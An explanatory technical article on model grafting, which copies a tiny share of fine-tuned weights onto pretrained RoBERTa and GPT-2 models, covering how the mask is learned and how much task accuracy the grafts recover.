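# Model grafting: copying a tiny share of fine-tuned weights onto a pretrained language model

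## What a grafted model is

Model grafting is a method for studying fine-tuned language models. A grafted model takes a small set of its weights from the fine-tuned version of a model and the rest from the same model before fine-tuning. If it performs the new task nearly as well as the fully fine-tuned model, that small set of changes was enough to produce the ability.

Four researchers at Princeton introduced model grafting in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models* (Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues, 2023). They reported that copying about 0.01 percent of a small language model's fine-tuned weights onto the pretrained model kept at least 95 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy on most of the tasks they tried.

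### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions that turns text into probabilities for words. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in that chain, including biases, the constants a layer adds to its result.

Pretraining gives the weights their first useful values. To pretrain RoBERTa, the main model in the grafting experiments, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) collected over 160 gigabytes of English text, hid some of the words and trained the network to fill them in. This needs no human labels. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a much smaller set of labelled examples, such as film reviews marked positive or negative.

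At each step of fine-tuning, the training program computes a gradient for each weight, which measures how much a small increase in that weight would raise or lower the error. It then shifts all the weights slightly. The total shift, fine-tuned weights minus pretrained weights, is the update (some papers call it the task vector). *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) points out that the update from ordinary fine-tuning contains as many numbers as the model itself.

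One would therefore expect a newly learned skill to be spread throughout the network. Nothing in the procedure favors using few weights, and every input passes through all the layers. Panigrahi and colleagues start from this expectation and question it, asking where in the model the skills from fine-tuning are.

The researchers who proposed model grafting use "skill" narrowly, to mean the ability to perform the task used for fine-tuning. Earlier work had looked for neurons whose activity correlates with success at a task. The researchers wanted to identify the specific weights responsible, and they objected that a neuron's activity doesn't single these out because it depends on the input and on a great many weights.

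### The definition

A graft needs three lists of equal length: the pretrained weights, the fine-tuned weights, and a mask of zeros and ones. The rule, applied to each weight separately, is

graft = pretrained + mask × (fine-tuned − pretrained)

Where the mask is one, the pretrained value cancels and the weight takes its fine-tuned value. Where the mask is zero, the weight stays as pretraining left it. The weights with a one form the region, and their share of the total is the density. (The original paper calls this share "sparsity", so a "sparsity of 0.01%" there means that 0.01 percent of the weights change.)

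Here is an invented network with six weights and a mask that selects two of them:

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.30 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.52 | −0.21 | 0.40 | 0.75 | −0.65 | 0.34 |
| Update | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.30 | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.04 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Graft | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.34 |

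The density is two in six, or 33 percent. The mask includes weight 6, which barely changed, and leaves out weight 5, which changed a lot. The definition allows this because a region can be any set of weights, including ones that changed little or are in different layers. There is no training after the weights are copied.

A mask of all zeros gives back the pretrained model, and a mask of all ones gives the fine-tuned model. Panigrahi and colleagues want a tiny region whose graft has a low loss on the task (classification error, or a smoother measure of error), close to that of the fine-tuned model. These aims conflict, since adding weights to the region brings the graft closer to the fine-tuned model but makes the region less informative about where the skill is.

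With six weights, there are only 15 masks with two ones, so one could try them all. With tens of millions of weights, there are far too many masks to try, so the researchers use optimization to search for a good one.

### What 0.01 percent counts

Panigrahi and colleagues report that a region of 0.01 percent of RoBERTa-base holds fewer than 8,500 weights, which implies a total of about 85 million. RoBERTa-base, the smaller of the two standard RoBERTa models, has about 125 million weights, and 0.01 percent of that is about 12,500.

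The missing 40 million weights are almost all in the embedding table, which assigns a list of numbers to each entry in the model's vocabulary. The researchers froze this table during fine-tuning. They also froze the output layer, which turns the network's last result into word probabilities and starts out as an exact copy of the table. Fine-tuning doesn't change frozen weights, so it makes no difference whether a mask includes them.

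The network has 12 layers that work with lists of 768 numbers. Each layer has four attention matrices of 768 by 768 and two feed-forward matrices of 768 by 3,072, which makes about 7.1 million weights per layer and 85 million for all twelve. A vocabulary of roughly 50,000 entries with 768 numbers each adds about 38 million. The 8,500 weights are about 0.01 percent of the weights in the layers, but closer to 0.007 percent of the whole model. The difference is small, but it matters when comparing the figure with those of other methods, which often divide by the full count.

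A region this small takes little storage. A graft file holds the value of each weight in the region and its position in the network. At four bytes for each value and four for each position, 8,500 weights take up 68 kilobytes. The full weights file in Hugging Face's *roberta-base* repository, at four bytes per weight, is 499 megabytes, about 7,000 times as large. The frozen embeddings don't need to be saved again for every task, but even without them a full copy takes about 340 megabytes, 5,000 times as much as the graft. Using a graft also requires the pretrained model, but one copy serves any number of tasks. A hundred grafts plus the pretrained model would take up about half a gigabyte, compared with about 50 gigabytes for a hundred fully fine-tuned models.

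The small share of copied weights is interesting mainly for what researchers might learn from it about ordinary fine-tuning. Panigrahi and colleagues also mention compact storage as a benefit, particularly where one model serves many tasks or users, but it was not their reason for grafting, and other methods already store fine-tuned models compactly.

### The models and tasks

Most of the experiments fine-tune RoBERTa-base on 13 tasks, all of which ask for a label for a short text or a pair of texts. Six of them belong to GLUE, a collection of language tests that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, assembled from existing datasets. Seven of the thirteen come up repeatedly in the results:

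| Task | Input | Question |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | A sentence from a film review | Is it positive or negative? |
| MPQA | A phrase of about three words from the news | Is the opinion positive or negative? |
| AGNews | A news item | What is its topic? |
| QNLI | A question and a sentence from Wikipedia | Does the sentence contain the answer? |
| QQP | Two questions from the website Quora | Do they mean the same? |
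| MNLI | Two sentences, from ten kinds of source | Does the first entail the second, contradict it, or neither? |
| SNLI | Two sentences, mostly shorter than in MNLI | The same as for MNLI |

The other six are CR and MR (sentiment in reviews), TREC (the type of answer a question calls for), Subj (subjective or objective), RTE (entailment) and MRPC (paraphrase). The paper reports accuracy for every task except QQP and MRPC, whose two classes are unequal in size. For those it reports the F1 score, which combines the share of the model's positive answers that are correct with the share of positive examples it finds.

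Standard fine-tuning puts a new output layer with random weights on top of the network and trains it together with the rest. Gao, Fisch and Chen (2020), in *Making Pre-trained Language Models Better Few-shot Learners*, instead turned each task into the fill-in-the-blank exercise used in pretraining, a method that suits grafting well. To classify a film review, they add "It was" and a blank to the end, then compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible" for the blank. For MNLI, the blank goes between the two sentences, and the candidates are "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". With only 16 training examples per class, a larger RoBERTa model reached 92.7 percent on SST-2 with this method, compared with 81.4 percent with standard fine-tuning.

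Panigrahi and colleagues use the hand-written prompts from that work. Prompt-based fine-tuning adds no new weights, so every fine-tuned weight has a pretrained counterpart, and the graft is well defined for the whole network. It also means the pretrained model can produce answers for the task before any fine-tuning, so part of a graft's accuracy may not come from the fine-tuned weights in the region.

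The experiments train the model on either 64 or 4,096 examples per class, called the 64-shot and 4096-shot settings. For a task with two classes, that makes 128 or 8,192 examples. The researchers average over five randomly drawn training sets. In the 4096-shot setting, they trained the model until it labelled every training example correctly. For some tasks, 4,096 examples per class can only be an upper limit. In the versions of the datasets that Gao and colleagues prepared, SST-2 has 6,920 training examples, MRPC 3,668, RTE 2,490 and CR 1,775. Panigrahi and colleagues probably used the same versions, since they mention that none of their sentiment datasets has more than 10,000 training examples. TREC has no 4096-shot result.

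The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, will also matter. At each step, stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a small random batch of examples and moves every weight against its gradient, in proportion to the gradient's size. AdamW divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients, so weights with small gradients can move about as far as weights with large ones. It also shrinks all weights slightly toward zero. The main experiments use SGD, which performed about as well as AdamW once the embeddings were frozen.

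To test a different kind of model, the researchers repeated the work on GPT-2 small, which predicts the next word instead of filling in blanks. The grafted region had to be five times as dense, at 0.05 percent or just under 42,500 weights, which again implies a total of 85 million. Both models are tiny by present standards. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion weights, 1,400 times as many as RoBERTa-base.

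### How grafting differs from similar methods

Grafting is easy to confuse with several older methods that also use only a small part of a network or a small number of trained values.

A lottery ticket is a small part of a network that can learn a task by itself. To find one, Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained a network, removed the weights closest to zero by setting them to zero, reset the remaining weights to the random values they had before training, and trained again. The remaining part, often 10 to 20 percent of the original network or less, reached the accuracy of the whole. A graft sets the weights outside the region to their pretrained values, which preserves everything the model learned in pretraining, and it involves no second round of training. When Panigrahi and colleagues set the weights outside the region to zero and did not retrain, even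 a region with 90 percent of the weights failed at the task. The few thousand weights of a graft therefore can't do the task alone, but work as a correction to a large model that is otherwise intact.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is the general name for methods that train only a few numbers in order to save memory and storage. Three of them serve as comparisons later on:

- BitFit trains only the biases and, where there is one, the task's output layer. According to *BitFit* (2021), the biases make up less than 0.1 percent of a model's weights.
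- LoRA freezes each pretrained weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product it adds to the frozen one.
- Adapters are small extra layers that the engineer inserts between the existing layers and trains while the rest of the network stays fixed.

All three methods fix in advance which numbers may change during training. Grafting starts with a model that was fine-tuned with everything outside the embeddings free to change, and selects weights afterwards. When BitFit succeeds, it therefore shows that training only the biases can solve a task, but not that ordinary fine-tuning works through the biases. One can turn a graft into a parameter-efficient method by going back to the pretrained model and training only the weights in the graft's region. Panigrahi and colleagues did this in a separate experiment (region re-training).

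LoRA also changes millions of weights, while a graft leaves almost all of them unchanged. For RoBERTa-base, Hu and colleagues trained about 0.3 million numbers, but the product of LoRA's two thin matrices generally changes every entry of the matrix to which they add it.

Finally, interpolation mixes two models by moving every weight the same fraction of the way from its pretrained to its fine-tuned value. WiSE-FT, a method from research on image models, does this. In the formula above, this replaces the zeros and ones of the mask with a single fraction. Interpolation therefore scales down every change by the same factor, while a graft keeps a few changes in full and discards the rest. With a fraction of one half, weight 3 in the invented network would be 0.25 instead of 0.40, and weight 5, which the graft leaves at −0.40, would move to −0.525.

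## How the mask is learned

### The search problem

Panigrahi and colleagues start with a pretrained model, its fine-tuned version, labelled examples of the task, and a limit s on the number of weights they will copy. They look for the mask that solves this problem:

minimize L(pretrained + mask × update), where each entry of the mask is 0 or 1 and at most s entries are 1

L is the loss of the grafted model on the task. Both sets of weights stay fixed, and only the mask varies.

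There are more than 10^37,000 ways to choose 8,500 weights out of 85 million. Testing each weight separately and keeping the best ones would still require running the model 85 million times, and it would miss interactions between weights. Two changes may help only together, or one may make the other unnecessary.

Neural network training avoids this kind of search by following gradients, which requires small changes. A mask entry that has to be zero or one can't change slightly, so every method that learns such a mask has this problem. *Adding New Tasks to a Single Network with Weight Transformations* (2018), which uses masks to adapt one network to several tasks, says that optimizing the masks directly would turn learning into a combinatorial problem. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), which uses masks to remove weights from a network, calls direct optimization intractable. Like Panigrahi and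 colleagues, both works replace the zeros and ones with continuous numbers during training.

### Soft masks and the base mask

In a soft mask, each entry can take any value between zero and one. An entry of 0.3 moves its weight 30 percent of the way from its pretrained value to its fine-tuned value. This resembles interpolation, except that every weight has its own fraction. The loss now changes smoothly with each entry, so the training program can compute a gradient.

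To keep the entries between zero and one, the researchers give every weight an adjustable number S and pass it through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−S). S can be any real number, while the sigmoid always lies between zero and one:

| S | sigmoid(S) | Slope at S |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.00005 | 0.00005 |
| −5 | 0.0067 | 0.0066 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 0.045 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.045 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0066 |

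The slope is the rate at which the sigmoid changes as S changes. It equals sigmoid(S) × (1 − sigmoid(S)).

The smooth version of the problem no longer contains the limit s. Nothing in it prevents the optimization from pushing millions of entries toward one, which would bring back something close to the fully fine-tuned model. Panigrahi and colleagues keep the region small by starting from a small region and stopping after a few steps. They call the starting region the base mask and build the soft mask on top of it:

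mask = base × (1 − sigmoid(S)) + (1 − base) × sigmoid(S)

The mask entry is sigmoid(S) for a weight outside the base mask, where base is zero, and 1 − sigmoid(S) for a weight inside it, where base is one. In both cases, sigmoid(S) is the difference between the entry and its base value. The researchers start S where the sigmoid is close to zero, so the first soft mask is almost identical to the base mask. As S rises for a weight, that weight enters the region if it was outside the base mask and leaves if it was inside.

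S can't start too low, because the slope also approaches zero there. At −10, the slope is nearly 150 times smaller than at −5, so the loss would hardly change S.

For their main results, the researchers use the 0.001 percent of weights that moved most in fine-tuning as the base mask. That is about 850 weights, while the finished region can have up to 8,500, in which case at least nine in ten come from the optimization. The weights that moved most make a much worse graft on their own at such low densities. When the researchers compare regions of different sizes, they start from a base mask of the target density. For models fine-tuned on several tasks at once, they usually start from an empty base mask, so the procedure doesn't depend on being given the weights that moved most.

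### Which weights the gradient favors

Take a weight outside the base mask. Its value in the soft graft is pretrained + sigmoid(S) × update. A change in S changes the mask entry, which changes the weight, which changes the loss. By the chain rule, the gradient for S is the product of these three rates of change:

gradient for S = loss gradient × update × sigmoid(S) × (1 − sigmoid(S))

The loss gradient is the weight's ordinary gradient, measured at the current soft graft. The slope of the sigmoid is always positive, so the sign of the result depends only on the loss gradient and the update. When these two have opposite signs, moving the weight toward its fine-tuned value lowers the loss, and gradient descent raises S, which adds more of the update to the graft.

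The product also estimates how much the loss would change if the weight moved the full distance that fine-tuning moved it. Suppose that fine-tuning shifted one weight by 0.001 and that its loss gradient is −0.0001. The product is −0.0000001. Another weight shifted by only 0.0001, but its loss gradient is −0.01, so the product is −0.000001. If both weights have the same S, the update to S is ten times as large for the second weight, although that weight moved a tenth as far. The optimization can therefore select a different region from the weights that moved most. If fine-tuning left a weight unchanged, the update is zero, which keeps the frozen embeddings out of the region.

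For weights inside the base mask, the sign is reversed. If returning a weight to its pretrained value lowers the loss, S rises and the weight leaves the region.

The estimate assumes that the loss changes linearly and that all other weights stay fixed. That is probably accurate for one small update, but less so for thousands of updates together. The training program therefore recomputes the gradients at every step, with the changes so far included. If a newly added weight makes another one unnecessary, the gradient toward including the other one shrinks. A single ranking of all weights at the start couldn't account for this. The method finds a good region, but it isn't guaranteed to be the best or only one.

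### A learning rate of ten million

SGD multiplies each gradient by a number called the learning rate to get the size of a step. Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa with learning rates between 0.001 and 0.01. They learned the mask with a rate of ten million, at least a billion times as high.

An example with made-up numbers shows why. Let S be −5, the update 0.0001 and the loss gradient −0.01. The gradient for S is then

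−0.01 × 0.0001 × 0.0066 = −0.0000000066

With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step would raise S by less than a ten-billionth. S would need about 16 billion steps to rise from −5 to 0, where the mask entry is one half. With a learning rate of ten million, the first step raises S by 0.066, to about −4.93. The following steps are larger because the slope increases as S rises. If the loss gradient stays the same, S passes zero on the 18th step, and one step later the mask entry is 0.95.

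With a tenth of this push, a weight's S rises only to about −3.9 after 100 steps, and its mask entry to 0.02. A tenfold difference in push therefore becomes a nearly all-or-nothing difference in the mask. A short run keeps the region small because a weight enters it only if copying that weight lowers the loss fast enough for S to leave the flat part of the sigmoid before the run ends. The push needed depends on the number of steps, the learning rate and the starting value of S. If S starts at −5, a weight needs an estimated loss reduction of about 0.00000016 for its mask entry to reach one half within 100 steps.

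Other methods for learning masks have a milder version of the same scaling problem. *Piggyback* (2018) adapts a network to new tasks by learning which of its existing weights to switch off, so the gradient for each mask entry is scaled by the size of the corresponding weight. The paper suggests starting the mask values in proportion to the weights, using a separate learning rate for each layer, or using an optimizer such as Adam that adjusts the scale automatically. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) learns soft masks over the weights of pretrained models. Its gradient has the same form as in grafting, with the weight in place of the update. Updates are usually much smaller than weights, which is why grafting needs such an extreme learning rate.

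Adam would remove the need for it, but might not suit grafting. Like AdamW, it would move weights with small but consistent gradients about as fast as weights with large ones. A short run with plain SGD separates the two groups because they move at different speeds.

Panigrahi and colleagues run the mask optimization for 100 steps with 1,024 examples per step. For a two-class task with 4,096 examples per class, this amounts to 12.5 passes through the training set. In the 64-shot setting, every step uses all the examples. In another experiment, they used up to 50,000 examples per class, made ten times as many passes, and kept the other settings the same.

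### From soft values to zeros and ones

A graft needs a mask of zeros and ones, so the soft values must be rounded at the end. Panigrahi and colleagues don't specify a rounding rule. They also don't give a starting value for S, only the condition that its sigmoid is close to zero. Someone reproducing the work from the paper would have to choose both. Rounding at one half is the obvious rule, but keeping the 8,500 highest entries would also stay within the limit, and the two rules can select different regions. The starting value affects how many weights the mask selects in 100 steps.

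The soft graft also differs from the final one by including a small part of every weight's update. If S starts at −5, each weight outside the base mask initially receives 0.67 percent of its update. The mask entries for 85 million weights then add up to about 570,000, compared with 8,500 for the finished mask. Training therefore optimizes the mask with a small fraction of the entire update present, and rounding then removes that fraction. The paper's accuracies already include any harm from rounding, because they come from the rounded grafts, which have fewer than 8,500 copied weights.

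Several related methods try to reduce the mismatch. *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking* (2021) learns masks over a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes for an input, and adds a constraint that pushes the soft mask values toward zero or one during training. After training, it sets entries with an expected value above 0.5 to one and the rest to zero. *Domain-Aware Pruning* gradually lowers a "temperature", which makes the soft mask behave more like a hard one, and applies a strict cutoff after training.

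The mask can also be hard from the start. *Learning to Win Lottery Tickets in BERT Transfer via Task-agnostic Mask Training* (2022) sets each mask entry to one if an underlying real number reaches a threshold, and to zero otherwise. The threshold has no useful gradient, so training updates the underlying number using the gradient for the mask entry (a "straight-through" estimate). The loss is always computed with a mask of zeros and ones, but the gradient is only approximate.

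Panigrahi and colleagues don't say in their list of settings which examples they train the mask on. But in their theoretical appendix, they count the regions that the procedure could find on different training datasets for the same task, which implies that they learn the mask from training examples and keep the test examples for measuring accuracy. The labels therefore influence a graft twice, in fine-tuning and in choosing the region, so mask training could itself teach the model part of the task.

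### A penalty on the size of the region

He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Localize-and-Stitch*, modified the procedure for a practical purpose. They wanted to merge several fine-tuned models into one by finding a small region for each task and copying all the regions onto the same pretrained model. Where regions overlap, they average the updates. To find each region, they minimize

L(pretrained + sigmoid(S) × update) + λ × (the sum of sigmoid(S) over all weights)

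The second term is an L1 penalty with strength λ. The soft mask is sigmoid(S) itself, with no base mask in the formula, and each entry is rounded to zero or one at the end.

The penalty changes the gradient for S to

(loss gradient × update + λ) × sigmoid(S) × (1 − sigmoid(S))

λ works like a price for each weight. S now rises only if moving the weight to its fine-tuned value would lower the loss by more than λ, according to the straight-line estimate. In the original procedure, S rises for any weight that helps at all, and only the end of the run keeps the weak ones out. The penalty allows a longer run without an ever larger region.

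He and colleagues also consider their formula more straightforward because S determines the mask directly. The difference is mostly notational. Since 1 − sigmoid(S) equals sigmoid(−S), reversing the sign of S for the weights in the base mask turns the original formula into sigmoid(S) for every weight. SGD then takes the same steps as before. The base mask just sets the starting values of S, which are high for the top movers and low for all other weights.

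He and colleagues make a similar choice, starting S at 3 for the top movers, where the sigmoid is 0.95, and at 0 for all other weights. Because the sigmoid of 0 is one half, nearly every weight begins halfway between its pretrained and fine-tuned values. Their optimization therefore starts close to an even mixture of the two models and has to remove most weights from the mask, whereas the original starts close to the pretrained model and adds weights to the mask.

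In their main experiments, they aim for a density of 1 percent, a hundred times that of the Princeton grafts. They use 64 labelled validation examples per class, ten passes in batches of 16, a learning rate of ten million and a λ of 0.00001. The last two numbers are hard to reconcile with the formula. The sigmoid's slope at S = 0 is 0.25, so the penalty alone would lower S by 10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.25 = 25 in the first step. The sigmoid is so flat at −25 that the weight could hardly return to the mask. The code may scale the penalty differently, for instance by averaging it over the weights instead of summing it.

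Learning a mask takes little data and time. With 8 examples per class, the merged model was already more accurate than one made from the top movers without any data. Accuracy rose with more examples, and on image tasks it was still rising at 512 per class. The examples don't have to come from the original fine-tuning data. For GPT2-XL, a larger version of GPT-2, He and colleagues learned the masks from other datasets with a similar purpose, because the test sets had no training portion. For RoBERTa-base, finding and merging the regions for twelve tasks took 5,130 seconds, or about seven minutes per task.

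### How the two procedures compare

He and colleagues tested both procedures on RoBERTa-base with twelve language tasks and on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and text, with eight image tasks. The table gives average scores, which are accuracies except for one language task with an F1 score:

| Model | Language tasks | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned separately for each task | 0.811 | 0.905 |
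| Graft, L1 penalty | 0.804 | 0.895 |
| Graft, original procedure | 0.801 | 0.871 |
| Merged model, L1 penalty | 0.759 | 0.799 |
| Merged model, original procedure | 0.763 | 0.781 |

The original procedure and the L1 variant perform almost equally on the language tasks. The original produced the better graft on seven of the twelve tasks and a slightly better merged model. The L1 variant's grafts scored 0.003 higher on average, mostly because of TREC, where the variant scored 0.918 and the original 0.884. Without TREC, the averages differ by less than 0.001. He and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied between runs, and a difference of 0.003 could easily be chance.

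The difference is clearer on the image tasks, where the L1 variant beat the original procedure by 2 to 4 percentage points on seven tasks and tied it on the eighth. Its grafts scored an average of 1 point below the fine-tuned models, while the original procedure's grafts scored 3.4 points below.

He and colleagues suggest that early stopping is the cause, because it leaves the original mask only partly optimized. This is plausible, since more training steps improve the choice of weights but also add weights to the region. A researcher who stops early to keep the region small therefore gets a less well-chosen set of weights.

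The number of steps gives this explanation some support. With their settings, the L1 variant takes 40 steps per class, or 80 for a two-class task and 400 for a ten-class image task. Panigrahi and colleagues used 100 steps for the original. If He and colleagues kept that number, the original had the shorter run on every task with more than two classes. The L1 variant won on all three such language tasks, TREC, SNLI and MNLI, and on most of the image tasks. However, the one tie was on SUN397, a set of scene photographs with 397 classes, where the difference in steps would have been by far the largest.

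The learning rate could also be responsible for the gap. How far each step moves S depends on the size of the updates and loss gradients, which differ between models, and Panigrahi and colleagues chose the learning rate of ten million for RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, He and colleagues did the fine-tuning themselves by the Princeton procedure, but they used ready-made CLIP models from other researchers, and the same learning rate and 100 steps may suit those models poorly. Varying the learning rate and the number of steps on CLIP at a fixed density would show how much of the gap comes from the missing penalty.

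## How much of the fine-tuned accuracy a graft recovers

With 4,096 training examples per class, the fine-tuned RoBERTa-base models average 92.0 on the single-sentence tasks, and their grafts average 91.3. On the six sentence-pair tasks, the fine-tuned models average 84.3 and the grafts average 80.9. Panigrahi and colleagues got these results by copying at most 0.01 percent of the fine-tuned weights.

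| Task | Fine-tuned, 64-shot | Graft, 64-shot | Fine-tuned, 4096-shot | Graft, 4096-shot | Same label, 4096-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 90.5 | 89.7 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 95.3% |
| AGNews | 88.2 | 86.8 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 95.1% |
| QNLI | 77.8 | 76.7 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 88.9% |
| MNLI | 67.5 | 64.6 | 81.8 | 78.0 | 86.4% |
| Single-sentence average | 89.1 | 87.7 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 95.2% |
| Sentence-pair average | 73.3 | 70.6 | 84.3 | 80.9 | 88.9% |

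The 64-shot average for single-sentence tasks includes TREC, which has no 4096-shot result. The score drops more on TREC than on any other task, from 93.1 with fine-tuning to 86.8 with grafting. Without TREC, the 64-shot average over the other six tasks falls only from 88.4 to 87.8.

### Which answers change

Two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. The last column of the table therefore shows how often the graft and the fine-tuned model choose the same label for a test example. (The running text of the paper gives averages of 93 and 86 percent, but the scores for the individual tasks average 95.2 and 88.9.)

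When the graft and the fine-tuned model disagree on a two-class task, exactly one of them is right, so the disagreement rate and the accuracy gap determine how many answers improve and how many get worse. On SST-2, they disagree on 4.7 percent of the sentences and their accuracies differ by 0.1 points, so the graft must be right in about half of the disagreements. It corrects nearly a third of the fine-tuned model's mistakes and makes about as many new ones. On QNLI, they disagree on 11.1 percent of the examples. Only the fine-tuned model is right on 7.2 percent of the examples, and only the graft is right on 3.9 percent.

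The graft therefore reproduces the fine-tuned model's accuracy more closely than its individual answers. Still, the two models share many mistakes. They agree on 89 percent of the QNLI examples, but would agree on only 76 percent if their errors were independent. Any two models with the same pretraining would probably share some mistakes, however. Panigrahi and colleagues don't report how often two separately fine-tuned RoBERTa models agree, which would be a useful comparison.

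### Two measures of recovery

There are two natural ways to express how much a graft recovers:

accuracy ratio = graft / fine-tuned

share of gain = (graft − pretrained) / (fine-tuned − pretrained)

Panigrahi and colleagues use the accuracy ratio when they claim that grafts recover at least 95 percent of the fine-tuned performance. They use the share of gain only for models trained on several tasks at once.

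Calculating the share of the fine-tuning gain that a graft recovers requires the pretrained model's score, which the paper doesn't list for the single-task experiments. On four tasks, we can instead use the score of a random graft, which copies the same number of weights chosen at random. Copying ten times as many random weights changes these scores by at most 0.2 points, so they should be very close to the pretrained model's.

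| Task (4096-shot) | Pretrained (estimate) | Fine-tuned | Graft | Accuracy ratio | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.8 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 100% | 101% |
| AGNews | 65.8 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 98% | 94% |
| QNLI | 50.7 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 96% | 91% |
| QQP (F1) | 51.6 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 96% | 88% |

The accuracy ratio includes what the model could already do before fine-tuning. On SST-2, the pretrained model already has a ratio of about 84 percent, because it can classify many film reviews from the prompt alone. A graft with an accuracy of 87.7 percent would have a ratio of 95 percent but recover only 68 percent of the gain from fine-tuning. On QNLI, where the pretrained model's accuracy is close to chance, a graft must recover 88 percent of the gain to reach the same ratio.

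There are no random-graft scores for MNLI, SNLI and RTE, so the figures here assume that the pretrained model does at least as well as guessing. Guessing is right about a third of the time on MNLI and SNLI and half the time on RTE. Under that assumption, the grafts recover at most 92 percent of the gain from fine-tuning on MNLI and RTE, and at most 93 percent on SNLI.

The share of the fine-tuning gain that a graft keeps is the better measure for locating a skill, since the skill is whatever fine-tuning added. Grafts of 0.01 percent of the weights keep all of the gain on SST-2 and roughly nine-tenths of it on most sentence-pair tasks. The missing tenth is noticeable in use. On QNLI, the graft makes over a quarter more errors than the fine-tuned model.

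### Does every graft reach 95 percent?

Panigrahi and colleagues write that sparse grafts recover at least 95 percent of the fine-tuned performance on all datasets. Dividing the scores task by task confirms this for RoBERTa in the 4096-shot setting, where the lowest ratio is 95.4 percent, on MNLI. It doesn't hold everywhere else:

| Model and setting | Tasks below 95 percent |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base, 4096-shot | None of 12 |
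| RoBERTa-base, 64-shot | 3 of 13: TREC (93.2), MRPC (93.2), SNLI (94.2) |
| GPT-2 small, 4096-shot | 3 of 12: MNLI (93.5), MRPC (94.2), SNLI (94.5) |
| GPT-2 small, 64-shot | 2 of 12: SNLI (90.0), MNLI (93.6) |

That makes 41 passes out of 49, counting one GPT-2 result on Subj that rounds to 95.0. The misses are small, and some are within the variation between training sets. On SNLI, for instance, the 64-shot RoBERTa graft scored 72.1, below the 95 percent threshold of 72.7, but scores on that task varied by almost 2 points.

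Matching the fine-tuned model means little on some tasks. In the 64-shot setting, fine-tuned GPT-2 scores 53.9 on QNLI and 51.8 on RTE, where guessing would score about 50. The grafts match these scores, but the fine-tuned model had learned little for them to recover. The F1 scores on MRPC are also weak evidence. About two-thirds of its sentence pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered yes would have an F1 score of about 80, higher than the 64-shot RoBERTa graft's 76.9.

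Six of the eight misses are on tasks with more than two classes. It is unclear whether these tasks need more weights or whether 100 steps of mask training are too few to find the right ones. He and colleagues grafted 1 percent of RoBERTa-base with their L1 variant and reached an average accuracy ratio of 99.1 percent over twelve tasks, with at least 97 percent on each. The three lowest ratios were on MRPC, SNLI and TREC, the same tasks that fall short at 0.01 percent in the 64-shot setting. These results suggest that a larger region and a different search help but don't remove the difference between tasks.

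### How the density matters

For four tasks, Panigrahi and colleagues also report 4096-shot grafts of increasing density:

| Density | SST-2 | AGNews | QNLI | QQP (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 92.4 | 91.1 | 84.7 | 76.3 |
| 0.05% | 92.5 | 89.9 | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| 0.1% | 92.5 | 90.8 | 86.0 | 78.2 |
| 1% | 92.3 | 91.0 | 86.5 | 78.7 |
| 100% (fine-tuned) | 92.3 | 92.7 | 88.0 | 79.6 |

Grafting the first 8,500 weights recovers most of the accuracy gained from fine-tuning. Adding more than 800,000 others closes about half of the remaining gap on average. The share of the gain recovered rises from 91 to 96 percent on QNLI and from 88 to 97 percent on QQP.

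On AGNews, however, the score falls when the region grows from 0.01 to 0.05 percent, and at 1 percent it is no better than at 0.01 percent. A limit of 0.05 percent allows every region that a limit of 0.01 percent allows, so the best region under the higher limit can't have a higher training loss. The drop is probably due to the search, or to chance differences between training and test examples. A graft's score is for the region the search found, which may not be the best one at that density.

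The amount of training data also seems to affect the density. In a further experiment, Panigrahi and colleagues merged four small sentiment datasets into one, fine-tuned RoBERTa on up to 50,000 examples per class, and used regions of 0.03 percent, or about 25,500 weights.

| Task | Fine-tuned | 0.03% graft | 0.12% graft | Accuracy ratio at 0.03% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (merged) | 89.2 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 100% |
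| AGNews | 92.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 99% |
| QNLI | 91.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 | 97% |
| SNLI | 88.6 | 85.9 | 86.3 | 97% |

They point out that the region grew much less than the training data, which increased about tenfold. They take this as a hint that each task has its own "intrinsic dimensionality", a number of adjustable values that is enough to learn the task however many examples there are.

The experiment doesn't establish how many weights the larger dataset needs, though. Panigrahi and colleagues also trained the masks for longer, which lets more weights into the region. They report no 0.01 percent grafts for these models, and such grafts might have done nearly as well. They also write that GPT-2 small requires denser regions, of 0.05 percent, but they report no results for it at any other density. At 0.05 percent, the 4096-shot GPT-2 grafts lose an average of 1.2 points on single-sentence tasks,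 slightly more than RoBERTa's, and 3.4 on sentence-pair tasks, the same as RoBERTa's. They agree with their fine-tuned models less often than RoBERTa's do, on 93 percent of single-sentence examples and 84 percent of sentence pairs.

The form of fine-tuning seems to matter less. When the researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa with a new output layer instead of prompts, they found sparse grafts that worked about equally well.

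### Images and larger language models

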